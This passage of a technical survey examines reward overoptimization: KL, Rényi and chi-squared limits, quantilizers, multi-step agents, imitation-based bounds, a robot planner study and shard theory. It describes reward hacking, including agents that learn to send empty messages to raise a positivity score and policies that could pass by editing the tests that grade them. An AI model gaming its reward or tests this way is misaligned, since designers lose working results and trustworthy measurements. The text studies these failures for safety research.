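When Zhang and colleagues trained on proxy scores raised to high powers, the gold score collapsed under a KL penalty. They repeated the training with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, running it for up to 1,500 steps and testing on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps. At every order, the gold score generally rose and then leveled off. In the attack using meaningless token sequences against a reward model, penalties of orders 2 and 4 also kept the second reward model's rating from falling and made the upper tail of the scores lighter.

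The improvement may come partly from weaker optimization. The penalty coefficient was 1 at every order, and since Dα is never smaller than the KL divergence, the same coefficient imposes a stricter limit at higher orders. A fairer test would tune the coefficient for each order and compare the highest gold scores.

The evidence that the transformed scores were heavy-tailed is also incomplete. For the eighth power, the team reports the average of exp(−0.4U), which rose from 1.8 to 5.8 million under the KL penalty. That average depends almost entirely on extremely low scores, around −48, but catastrophic Goodhart requires extremely high ones.

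Another test added random Weibull noise to the rewards, and the gold score again rose and leveled off at orders 2 to 10. The noise averaged zero for every response, so the policy had no systematic error to exploit. The reported runs also don't include a KL penalty for comparison.

### Choosing between the limits

| Limit | Assumption under the base policy | What it bounds | Cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
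| KL ≤ K | True value is sub-Gaussian | True value moves by at most σ√(2K) | Low: average the log ratio over sampled outputs |
| Chi-squared | True value has finite variance | True value moves by at most σ√χ² | Moderate: rare outputs can dominate the estimate |
| Rényi, order α > 1 | Finite moment of order α/(α−1) | True value moves by at most that moment's root times exp((α−1)Dα/α) | Higher as α grows, for the same reason |
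| Density ratio ≤ 1/q | Cost is never negative and has a finite mean | Expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's | About 1/q draws per output; no practical check for a trained network |

χ² is very hard to measure because a sample is likely to miss the outputs that contribute most to it. Suppose a trained policy produces some output once in 1,000 responses and the base policy produces it once in a billion. The density ratio is a million, so this output alone adds 1,000 to the coverage. A sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of missing it, which would make the estimate misleadingly low. Zhang and colleagues estimated Rényi divergences from only 16 prompts.

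A chi-squared penalty can therefore discourage large density ratios during training, but a low measured penalty after training is weak evidence that no large ratios exist. Methods that select from the base policy's samples avoid this problem. Best-of-n keeps every density ratio at or below n by construction, so its Rényi divergence is at most log n at every order, and the designer doesn't have to estimate it.

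## Applying the limits to agents that act over many steps

The best-of-n cap holds only if the selection is among complete outputs. An agent that browses the web or controls a robot takes many actions, and limiting each one separately protects far less than it seems to, because the deviations allowed at each step accumulate.

### How per-step limits add up

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and the observations that follow them. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy took it, so the density ratio of a trajectory is the product of the density ratios of its actions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

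KL of the trajectory = Eπ[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T]

where KLₜ compares the two policies' action probabilities at step t. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response uses 10 nats, about as much as best-of-60,000. If true value runs from 0 to 1, the σ√(2K) bound stops giving any protection after 200 tokens.

Density-ratio caps multiply, so a cap of 1/q per step becomes (1/q)^T over T steps. If a disaster requires five particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each one 1% of the time, the base policy causes the disaster once in ten billion trajectories. A quantilizer that samples each action from the top 1% could cause it every time, while one that samples whole trajectories from the top 1% causes it at most once in 100 million. Keeping the total cap at 100 over 1,000 steps by limiting each step equally would mean that no action could be more than about 0.5% more likely than under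 the base policy.

Chi-squared divergence grows faster than KL as steps accumulate. If the density ratios at different steps are independent, the per-step values of 1 + χ² multiply together. A small change with a KL of 0.01 nats has a χ² of about 0.02, so repeating it over 1,000 steps gives a total KL of 10 nats and a total χ² of about 400 million.

The limit therefore has to cover the whole trajectory whenever one action affects what happens later. If an agent instead does 1,000 unrelated tasks, and a disaster can arise only within a single task, a cap of 1/q on each task limits the increase in the expected number of disasters to a factor of 1/q.

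Limiting whole trajectories has two drawbacks. Spreading a KL budget of 10 nats evenly over 1,000 tasks leaves 0.01 nats for each, which can raise a normally distributed proxy score by at most 0.14 standard deviations per task. Selecting among complete trajectories also requires generating many and carrying out only one, so the agent needs a simulator or actions it can undo.

### KL penalties in current training

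Much recent training of language models uses *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the final answer. Several projects have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that later projects have copied, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. That explains why a limit would hinder training, but not why removing it is safe. Any safety has to come from the reward, which is 1 if the answer matches a known one and −1 otherwise.

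Other projects give different reasons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of its two GPUs. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which trains a medical model, also omits the penalty in its main runs, though a smaller pilot used coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01.

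When developers keep the penalty, it is often weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common coefficient and treats 1 as a stress test. If a coefficient of 0.04 applies to the KL of the whole response, then λ = 25. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, tilting multiplies the odds of a right answer by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. At the optimum, a model that was right once in a million attempts would be right more than 99.99% of the time, with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The same arithmetic applies to a trick that earns the reward without a right answer, such as editing the tests that grade a program. Real training reinforces only what it samples, so the trick's rarity may protect the designer more than the penalty does.

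The coefficient is also hard to interpret unless we know which policy the penalty refers to. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 made GRPO collapse on tasks with a single reward at the end. That penalty measured the distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch of data, so it stabilized training without limiting the total distance from the base policy.

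Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds at the same KL coefficient produce the same policy as one round with the coefficient divided by k. With a normally distributed proxy, that policy's KL divergence from the original is k² times that of one round, so four rounds of 1 nat end 16 nats away. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a matching schedule. The larger distance is therefore not harmful in itself, but the penalty in any one round no longer shows the total distance moved. *ARMOR* (2026) also uses resets, and notes that a policy can collapse onto a shortcut with little penalty if the reference policy already uses that shortcut.

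The usual KL penalty may also fail to preserve a model's existing abilities. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models forgot earlier skills and became less likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, whether they were trained with this penalty or without any KL term.

Developers report total KL much less often than KL coefficients, and most available measurements cover single tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, using a symmetric measure related to KL. More than 83% of token positions had barely changed after training with DAPO, which has no KL term, and over 98% had barely changed in a model trained with a more restrictive method. But divergence at a small share of tokens can still add up to a large total. If 2% of the tokens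 in a 10,000-token response diverged by 0.1 nats each, the whole response would diverge by 20 nats. The team also found that inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's responses gradually recovered the gain in accuracy.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing the base model Olmo-3-7B to begin its answers with two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay", raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. The model wrote the rest of each answer on its own. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%, and that training had raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

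Forcing an opening that has a probability of 0.14 under the base model adds about 2 nats of KL divergence, and the rest of the response adds none because the base model writes it. Over the average response of 6,700 tokens, this comes to 0.0003 nats per token. A designer watching the per-token average would see almost no change, even though the model's accuracy had nearly doubled. Wang and colleagues also found that different openings lead models to refuse or comply with requests, so a harmful change could add just as little KL divergence as this beneficial one.

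### Closeness to an imitator

A KL limit keeps an agent near its base policy. A language model's base policy imitates the people who wrote its training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an agent can stay near this policy and still behave differently from those people.

Their first point is that training an imitator to match a person, then keeping an agent's KL divergence from the imitator small, does not limit the agent's divergence from the person. Suppose a person never takes some action, and an imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitator, which training makes small, is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never would. An agent allowed a divergence of 1 nat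 from the imitator could take the action 30% of the time.

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable way the person might behave. It gives each program a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, then updates the weights on the person's past actions. Suppose an unprecedented event occurs. For every program that fits the person's past actions, another behaves identically until this event and then optimizes the proxy almost perfectly. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, which is enough to describe the proxy, the event, a number that sets the target score and a search procedure.

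The two programs made the same predictions until the event, so no amount of past data could have changed their relative weights. At least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight is therefore on programs that now pursue the proxy. An agent that does the same makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so

KL < Δ log 2 nats

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a bound that is still valid but about twice as loose.) The bound does not depend on how long the agent keeps acting after the event or on how safely the person behaved.

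The agent can also save its KL budget by imitating perfectly until something new happens and then using all of it, so a low KL early on is no evidence of safety later. More training data helps only by making simple events no longer new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

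Limits on density ratios have the same problem if they allow a ratio of 2^Δ, but a tight cap works better. If the imitator gives the dangerous behaviour a probability of 2^(−30), a quantilizer over whole trajectories with q = 0.01 produces it in at most about one in ten million trajectories.

The theorem shows that any fixed limit above Δ log 2 fails, however much data the imitator is trained on. It doesn't by itself show that a limit as tight as 20 nats would fail, because 20 nats corresponds to Δ = 29 bits, and nobody could write a search procedure in 29 bits of an ordinary programming language. The idealized imitator also cannot be computed, so whether real language models have the same weakness is an empirical question.

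The experiment addresses part of that question. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which was also the base policy. A second model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it or learned nothing. The team instead built the policy so that it could not exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

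With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty messages leave room for more replies in the episode. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more. With 10 nats, they fell silent less reliably. In both cases, they used most of the budget in the first few messages, after which silence was the likely continuation and added almost no KL divergence.

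The team then doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average KL per token. Empty messages became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agents' in 85%.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always produce behaviour that the base policy shows once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from real teachers than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. However, silence is an easy behaviour for any language model to continue, and the proxy rewarded it for a reason specific to this task. The experiment supports the claim that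 agents can reach simple, unhuman behaviours while staying close to an imitator in KL divergence, but it does not test whether the most dangerous policies are among them.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent that stays within a given KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the person.

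The agent would ask for help less often over time. However, nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models is only a rough substitute because its members may share mistakes.

### How much a safe proxy must convey

Cohen and colleagues assume that a near-maximal proxy score is dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy needs before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment perfectly.

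They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and do no harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world into something worthless. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold s that lies between the two. Let u be the average true reward from maximizing an uninformative proxy, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the *attainability* of outcomes, meaning the highest probability with which an agent trying to bring about one particular outcome would succeed, averaged over possible environments. A proxy that keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold must then carry at least

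(1/p) × KL(Bern(s)‖Bern(u)) bits

of information about the true reward, where Bern(s) is a coin that lands heads with probability s and the KL is in bits.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups and only one group is attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome in every group. The KL factor is the information needed for each group, and 1/p is the number of groups.

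With s = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the KL factor is 2.33 bits.

| Attainability p | Information required | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 0.3 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 0.3 terabytes |

The first of these is not prohibitive. A comparison between two outcomes carries at most one bit, so it would take 2.3 million comparisons, about eight times as many as in the largest dataset in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues. Ordinary text also carries information about what people want, and language models train on terabytes of it. The conclusion that no practical proxy is safe therefore follows only if attainability is far below one in a million or the KL factor is much larger.

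Marklund and colleagues use the example of an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor measures the information needed to find *some* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are and would reach terabytes only if they were almost unimaginably rare. If one in 100 is safe, picking one out takes about 6.6 bits, however long its full description is.

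They might be that rare, since most possible records are meaningless noise, but then a short rule could exclude most of the noise at once. The theorem rules out such a rule by assuming that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's, so nothing the designer conveys about one outcome helps with the next, whereas real preferences have a great deal of structure.

A second theorem allows some generalization by grouping outcomes into cells with the same reward and replacing the attainability of an outcome with that of a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little if all the outcomes in a cell are attainable together or not at all. The requirement can be much lower if attainability varies within a cell. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with probability 0.001. The agent can reach at least one 63% of the time, and the requirement falls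 from about 2,300 bits to 4. A broad category such as "the grid keeps running" seems closer to this case.

The theorem gives the minimum information a proxy needs to be safe, but a proxy that meets this minimum could still be unsafe. It also identifies the danger as depending on how rare good outcomes are, how many contingencies the proxy must cover, and how well preferences generalize.

Goldilocks' Law, the paper's other main result, concerns limited optimization. The agent starts from a random choice among the best policies available without any information, then shifts that choice toward policies with high proxy scores, subject to a KL penalty. For any positive number of bits, some proxy carrying at most that much information, optimized at some strength λ, gives a better result than no optimization. The only substantial condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

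The proof constructs a suitable proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number and adding independent noise. By the covariance identity, true value then initially rises at a positive rate, equal to that number times the average variance of true value among the starting policies.

The theorem guarantees only that suitably limited optimization brings some improvement, which may be tiny, although the paper's abstract describes the outcomes as "valuable". The theorem also gives no method for finding λ, and it covers only a proxy chosen to have harmless errors.

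### A robot planner with a learned reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures what happens when a robot re-optimizes a learned reward at every step. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it draws 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan for the next 20 actions, scores them with the reward model, and averages them, giving higher-scoring plans more weight. It then carries out the first action and plans again. A temperature, which corresponds to 1/λ, sets the strength of optimization. Optimization is weak at a temperature of 3, while at 0.01 the planner comes close to choosing the highest-scoring of the 256 plans.

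All the tasks were simulated. Two involved walking robots and used 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers. Others involved a robot arm and used labels from a program or from Bakshi and Bose themselves. The planner could use the exact simulator, so any difference between a learned reward and the true one came from errors in the reward model. The table gives the average true return.

| Task and labels | Imitating policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Calibrated search | Hard search on true reward |
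|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 357 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 539 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 840 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 852 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 959 | 1,139 |

Hard search did worse than the imitating policy in all five cases. With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. But hard search helped when the task was to open a window, raising true return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

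True return again followed the functional form that Gao and colleagues gave for best-of-n. It peaked at about 1.4 nats per planning step for the running robot and about 1.0 for the hopping robot, but fell from the start in the drawer and plate tasks.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not show which reward models would fail under optimization. The model trained on human labels ordered 97% of these comparisons correctly, the best of any Bakshi and Bose trained, yet it was the worst to optimize. The human labelers had called 55 of the 300 pairs ties, but the planner relied on the order of such close pairs. When Bakshi and Bose trained a model on all 300 pairs ordered by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never did when they trained on only the clear pairs. Another reward model ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07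 with true return among the planner's own proposals.

Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped much more. Using half of the 500 labels on trajectories that the planner had produced raised the drawer result under hard search from 504 to 834.

Bakshi and Bose also derive a check on the temperature. Suppose the planner uses the linear chi-squared weights, and let σX be the standard deviation of the proxy error among the current proposals. The best worst-case gain comes from lowering the temperature until

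temperature × √χ² = σX

The planner can compute the left side from its own weights. The left side equals σU, the standard deviation of the proxy scores, until the worst plan has lost all its weight, and then it falls. If σX is at least σU, no amount of search guarantees a gain. The rule maximizes the proxy gain minus σX√χ², the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, and applies that penalty to one step at a time.

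The designer still has to estimate σX. Bakshi and Bose rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and find the share c that the reward model orders the same way. For normally distributed scores, the correlation is ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and σX is σU√(1−ρ²). If the model gets 75 of the 100 pairs right, ρ is 0.71 and so is σX/σU. If it gets half or fewer right, the planner doesn't search.

When the pairs were ranked by true return, this calibrated search succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's return. It was much safer than hard search, but the designer would have done better on those tasks by running the imitating policy directly. The rule also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked them, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the person and the model made the same mistakes.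 With the other person's rankings, it opened in all 10.

Even a perfect estimate of σX protects only the choice made at each step. In the limit of hard search, a step amounts to best-of-256, which caps the density ratio at 256. Over a 150-step episode, the cap becomes 256¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, which is too large to be a useful limit. Harm can also come after the 20 actions that the planner considers. On the plate task, hard search chose plans with above-average true return over those 20 actions, and the losses came later. Even when hard search optimized the true reward, it made the hopping robot fall over.

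## Judging whether an agent that does not maximize is protected

Unlike Bakshi and Bose's planner, people rarely make decisions by hard search. Someone planning a free afternoon thinks of a few options and takes one that appeals, without searching all possible plans for the most appealing one. Shard theory is a hypothesis about how reinforcement learning forms values in people and AI systems. Alex Turner, who developed it with Quintin Pope, argues that an agent with values of this kind has no reason to seek out errors in its own judgement, so flawed values need not lead to the failures that a flawed proxy causes in a maximizer.

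### Values as many learned influences

*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) defines a *shard* as a computation that steers behaviour and is active only in certain contexts. Suppose a baby cries, an adult brings a red lollipop within reach, and the baby grabs and eats it. The sweet taste reinforces both the grabbing and the crying. Over time, simple habits like these link together into larger ones that respond to more situations.

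In an adult who values candy, the shard might consist of thousands of small habits. One makes the person reach for candy in plain view, another makes them plan a trip to the shop when they are hungry, and another makes them salivate at the word "candy". If the last one disappeared, the person would still value candy and get plenty of it. Turner concludes that values don't have to be exact to work.

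*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine main claims of the theory. Two of them are that shards generally care about things in the agent's world model rather than reward, and that the active shards bid for the plans they favor. On this view, the agent's values determine which plan it chooses, but the agent doesn't try to make those values output the highest possible number.

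### The case that such an agent avoids its own errors

Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children whose mothers want them to work hard at school. One child wants to work hard, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he learns what distorts his mother's ratings. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve the gym teacher slightly higher than she should. He then discovers that scribbling meaningless symbols on a blackboard would make her rate his plan at ten million, when a good plan normally gets 8 or 9. The first child may be just as clever, but the symbols are useless to him because writing them isn't work.

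Turner calls an agent like the second child a *grader-optimizer*, meaning that its main aim is a high evaluation. An agent can use evaluations without having this aim. In a comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023), Turner contrasts wanting to have fun with wanting a plan that one would rate as fun. Someone who wanted only the highly rated plan would accept one that tricked them into expecting fun they would never have.

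His other argument is that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking can predict where its judgement will fail. Suppose an agent that wants to make diamonds could study a plan written by a hostile superintelligence. If it did, it would be convinced the plan was excellent. But the agent can foresee this and expects that few diamonds would result, so it rates studying the plan poorly and never does it.

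Turner accepts that some errors will still affect the agent's decisions. For example, a researcher choosing among three projects might reject the best one because of a bad mood. Turner expects such errors to stay fairly small because no part of the agent searches for large ones.

### Errors by the designer's standards

Critics reply that the designer and the agent can disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose the designer wants diamonds but accidentally rewards the agent for making any pretty, transparent rock. The agent might later fill the world with clear quartz. It would have succeeded by its own standards without ever fooling itself, but the designer would have lost almost everything. The argument about the two children shows that an agent can protect what it values. Whether this also protects what the designer values depends on whether training produced the right values.

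Turner regards this as a different problem from Goodhart's law. In his example, a child likes mocha and a parent likes latte, but the child isn't looking for drinks that the parent will dislike. This is a fair description of the child's motives, but the designer's loss doesn't depend on motives. The covariance formula for the gain in true value holds for any way of choosing, including one that uses no score. If an agent's choices favor outcomes that are worse by the designer's standards, true value falls even if the agent has never maximized anything.

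Another critic doubts that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, because safety depends on how the agent came up with them. A third objects to dividing agents into two kinds. Searching near familiar plans, using good heuristics, knowing one's own weaknesses and having the right goal may each help, and an agent can have more or less of each. This critic suggests describing the agent as staying close to a starting distribution of plans. Turner doubts this description, since an agent with good values might still arrive at very unusual plans.

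### Gillen's rule for how hard to search

Jeremy Gillen starts from a similar idea of limited search but sets the limit by measuring how reliable the proxy is. The base policy imitates people. The proxy is a probability distribution, φ, which gives a range of plausible true values between 0 and 1 for each plan. Gillen then defines a cost for each plan:

cost = log(highest density φ ever assigns / density φ assigns to the plan's true value)

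The cost is small when the true value is about what φ predicted and large when φ gave that value a very low probability. The post adds a constant to keep the cost from going negative but gives the constant the wrong sign. A designer can estimate the average cost under the base policy from plans held out of training. Since the cost is never negative, the quantilizer guarantee limits its average under any policy with capped density ratios.

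Suppose φ is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 for every plan. The cost is then half the square of the error in standard deviations, and it averages 0.5 if φ is accurate. Choosing among ten plans raises the average cost at most tenfold, to 5. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most √10 × 0.05, or about 0.16, so the expected true value is at least the expected proxy score minus 0.16.

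Gillen's agent chooses the policy whose worst case is best across all the true values that satisfy the bound. In his simulated examples, this policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the highest-scoring plans because φ is too uncertain about them. He thinks this makes the designer's task easier, because learning everything people value is hard, while a rule as simple as "be less certain about situations unlike the training data" might be enough to mark where the proxy is unreliable.

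How much search the rule allows depends on how tight the bound is. Gillen cites a theoretical error bound of about 16% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose estimated error is 1.8%. If a designer overestimated the average cost by the same factor, a permitted density ratio of 100 would shrink to 11. Held-out data usually give a tighter estimate, but they may contain no examples of a rare disaster. Even if φ assigned that disaster almost no probability, the disaster's cost could dominate the true average cost. Gillen's examples use an artificial φ and an invented bound, so they illustrate the method without testing it on a real agent.

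Turner and Garrett Baker questioned whether quantilizers can work at all. They asked where the base distribution and the threshold would come from, and whether any threshold would select mostly good plans. Gillen answers that the base distribution should imitate people and that the proxy's measured reliability determines the threshold. He concedes that if plans were drawn uniformly at random from all possible plans, useful ones would be so rare that finding them would require an extremely reliable proxy.

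One commenter on Gillen's post shares Demski and Garrabrant's worry that developers will keep allowing more optimization until it is too late. Gillen hopes that people will be less inclined to change q if it is calculated than if it is chosen by hand. Another commenter raises the problem of plans with many steps. Gillen suggests choosing each action according to its probability in the quantilized distribution over whole plans, which would keep the limit on the whole plan, but the commenter points out that exact decompositions of this kind are rare. Gillen also notes that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes, and suggests penalizing plans that gain unusual amounts of power.

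The post originally claimed that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal grader. After Turner explained what he meant by a grader-optimizer, Gillen agreed to remove the paragraph containing that claim and guessed that an agent made of shards would act a bit like a soft optimizer.

### Counting the proposals

A designer can check Gillen's guess by treating the process that generates the agent's candidate plans as the base policy and the choice among those plans as the optimization. The result then depends on how much the choice can raise the probability of any plan, how often the agent thinks of plans it mistakenly finds appealing, and how those mistakes relate to true value.

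If the agent thinks of n plans independently and picks one, the best-of-n cap applies, so no plan becomes more than n times as likely. If it instead keeps thinking until a plan seems good enough, and a fraction a of its ideas pass, each passing plan becomes 1/a times as likely. An agent that accepts one idea in a million is therefore optimizing about as hard as one that takes the best of a million, even though it never looks for the best plan.

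Suppose an agent thinks of ten plans before each decision, and one plan in a million would be disastrous. The chance that it chooses a disastrous plan is at most one in 100,000. Over 100,000 decisions, the expected number of disasters is at most one, compared with 0.1 if the agent had carried out its first idea each time. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 10% to at most 63%. An agent that made 1,000 decisions a day would make 100,000 in 100 days, and a thousand copies of it would together make that many in less than three hours.

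The full tenfold increase occurs only if the disastrous plan looks better than all the alternatives. If it looks better than a fraction r of the agent's ideas, choosing the best-looking of n plans multiplies the probability of a rare disaster by about n·r^(n−1), because the other n − 1 plans must all look worse.

| Share of ideas that look worse than the disaster | Choosing among 3 | Choosing among 10 | Choosing among 100 |
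|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 3.9 | 0.003 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.1 | 37 |
| 100% | 3 | 10 | 100 |

Choosing among ten plans makes the disaster more likely than acting on the first idea would, but only if the disaster looks better than about 77% of the agent's ideas. Below that threshold, choosing makes the disaster less likely. Turner's argument about reflection implies that an agent will rank a plan low if it can foresee that the plan would fool it. This should help with disasters that the agent would regret. But it gives no reason to expect a low ranking for a disaster that is bad only by the designer's standards, such as the world full of quartz, which might look better to the agent than any other plan.

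### How much harm mild selection can do

Mild selection can still produce mistakes when bad proposals are common. If 5% of an agent's proposals are bad but look better than all the good ones, the agent will choose a bad one 14% of the time when it picks the best-looking of three, and 40% of the time when it picks from ten. A person comparing a few options could have the same problem.

If the true value of each decision lies between 0 and 1, making a one-in-a-million disaster ten times as likely lowers expected true value by less than 0.00001, and even a tiny improvement in ordinary decisions would outweigh that. The added risk can outweigh the improvement when the loss from a disaster can be far larger than the gain from an ordinary decision. Suppose an ordinary decision is worth 1 when the agent takes its first idea and 2 when it chooses among ten.

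| Cost of a disaster | Value per decision, first idea | Worst-case value per decision, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | −8 |

In the worst case, choosing among ten options is worthwhile only if the harm from a disaster is less than about 110,000 times the gain from choosing on an ordinary decision. Someone choosing a restaurant can safely ignore this condition, but an agent that runs a power grid might not meet it.

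In ordinary cases, mild selection can be harmful only if the errors depend on true value. In the earlier example of an evaluator that is noisier on wrong answers, choosing among ten answers raises the share of right ones from 50% to 63%, but choosing among 100 lowers it to 45%. An agent that considers ten options would be well protected here, even though its evaluator has the same flaw that makes stronger optimization harmful.

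A designer could estimate these quantities by recording an agent's proposals, having people assess a random sample, and checking how highly the agent ranked the bad ones. Common mistakes would show up quickly, but ruling out one-in-a-million disasters would again take millions of clean samples. Counting the proposals may also be difficult. A language model that reasons in text might write down three plans but consider and reject others without mentioning them, so the visible count is only a minimum.

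### When search builds on earlier choices

Turner roughly sketches how a planner that values diamonds might work. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes to it, and adopts one that it expects to produce more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. One critic objected that this is an ordinary optimizer whose target is its own estimate of diamonds. Turner answered that making local improvements is very different from searching all possible plans for the highest estimate.

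The protection local search gives depends on how a disaster would arise. Suppose one proposed change in a million is disastrous on its own. An agent that considers five changes in each of ten rounds sees 50 changes, so the risk is at most one in 20,000. But suppose the disaster takes ten harmless-looking changes in a row, and each proposal has a one-in-five chance of being the next change needed. A planner that accepted one random change per round would make all ten about once in ten million attempts. If each needed change looks better than its alternatives, Turner's planner would adopt it whenever it appeared among the five proposals, which happens 67% of the time. It would then complete the whole sequence in about 2% of attempts, roughly 180,000 times as often as the random planner, even though it never chooses among more than five options at once.

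### When the proposals or the values change

The cap of n is relative to the agent's current proposals, so it gives no protection against a change in the proposals themselves. This matters on Turner's own account, because he argues that the part of an agent that generates plans and the part that evaluates them develop together during training. An agent rewarded for making diamonds would tend to think of ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high evaluations would learn to think of plans such as studying how the evaluator works. Plans that the evaluator overrates might be among the second agent's most common proposals, and then choosing among only three proposals would give little protection.

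Repeated training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent always chooses the most appealing of ten ideas, and each round of training teaches it to propose straight away what it would previously have chosen. Each round multiplies the cap by ten, so after six rounds the agent's first idea is equivalent to the best of a million original ones. A bad plan that was originally one idea in a million, but looked better than everything else, would now be the agent's first idea 63% of the time. An observer would have seen the agent choose among only ten ideas at every stage.

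If the process for proposing plans and n are both fixed, the cap holds whatever values the agent uses to choose. But in an agent made of shards, the same values also influence which plans come to mind and how long the agent keeps looking. A change in values can therefore alter both the proposals and n, and past measurements of how the agent's errors relate to true value would no longer apply. Turner agrees with a critic that changing the relative strength of the shards could cause sudden shifts in behaviour, and he considers this a key source of danger.

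Some critics expect capable agents to stop relying on shards. One critic imagines the hard-working child moving to a tropical island to study remotely, where none of his classroom habits apply. To keep working hard, he has to recognize hard work as a goal and plan for it. The critic expects an advanced agent to do this with all its values and eventually combine them into one goal that it maximizes. People sometimes do something similar, as when a kind person reasons their way to extreme utilitarianism and abandons ordinary rules against causing harm.

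A reply to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reaches much the same conclusion about language models. It accepts that shard theory describes current models fairly well, since they are not maximizers and don't treat reward as their goal. But it argues that the theory doesn't rule out models becoming maximizers or adopting reward as their goal, and that both can be expected by default as models become more intelligent and reflect more.

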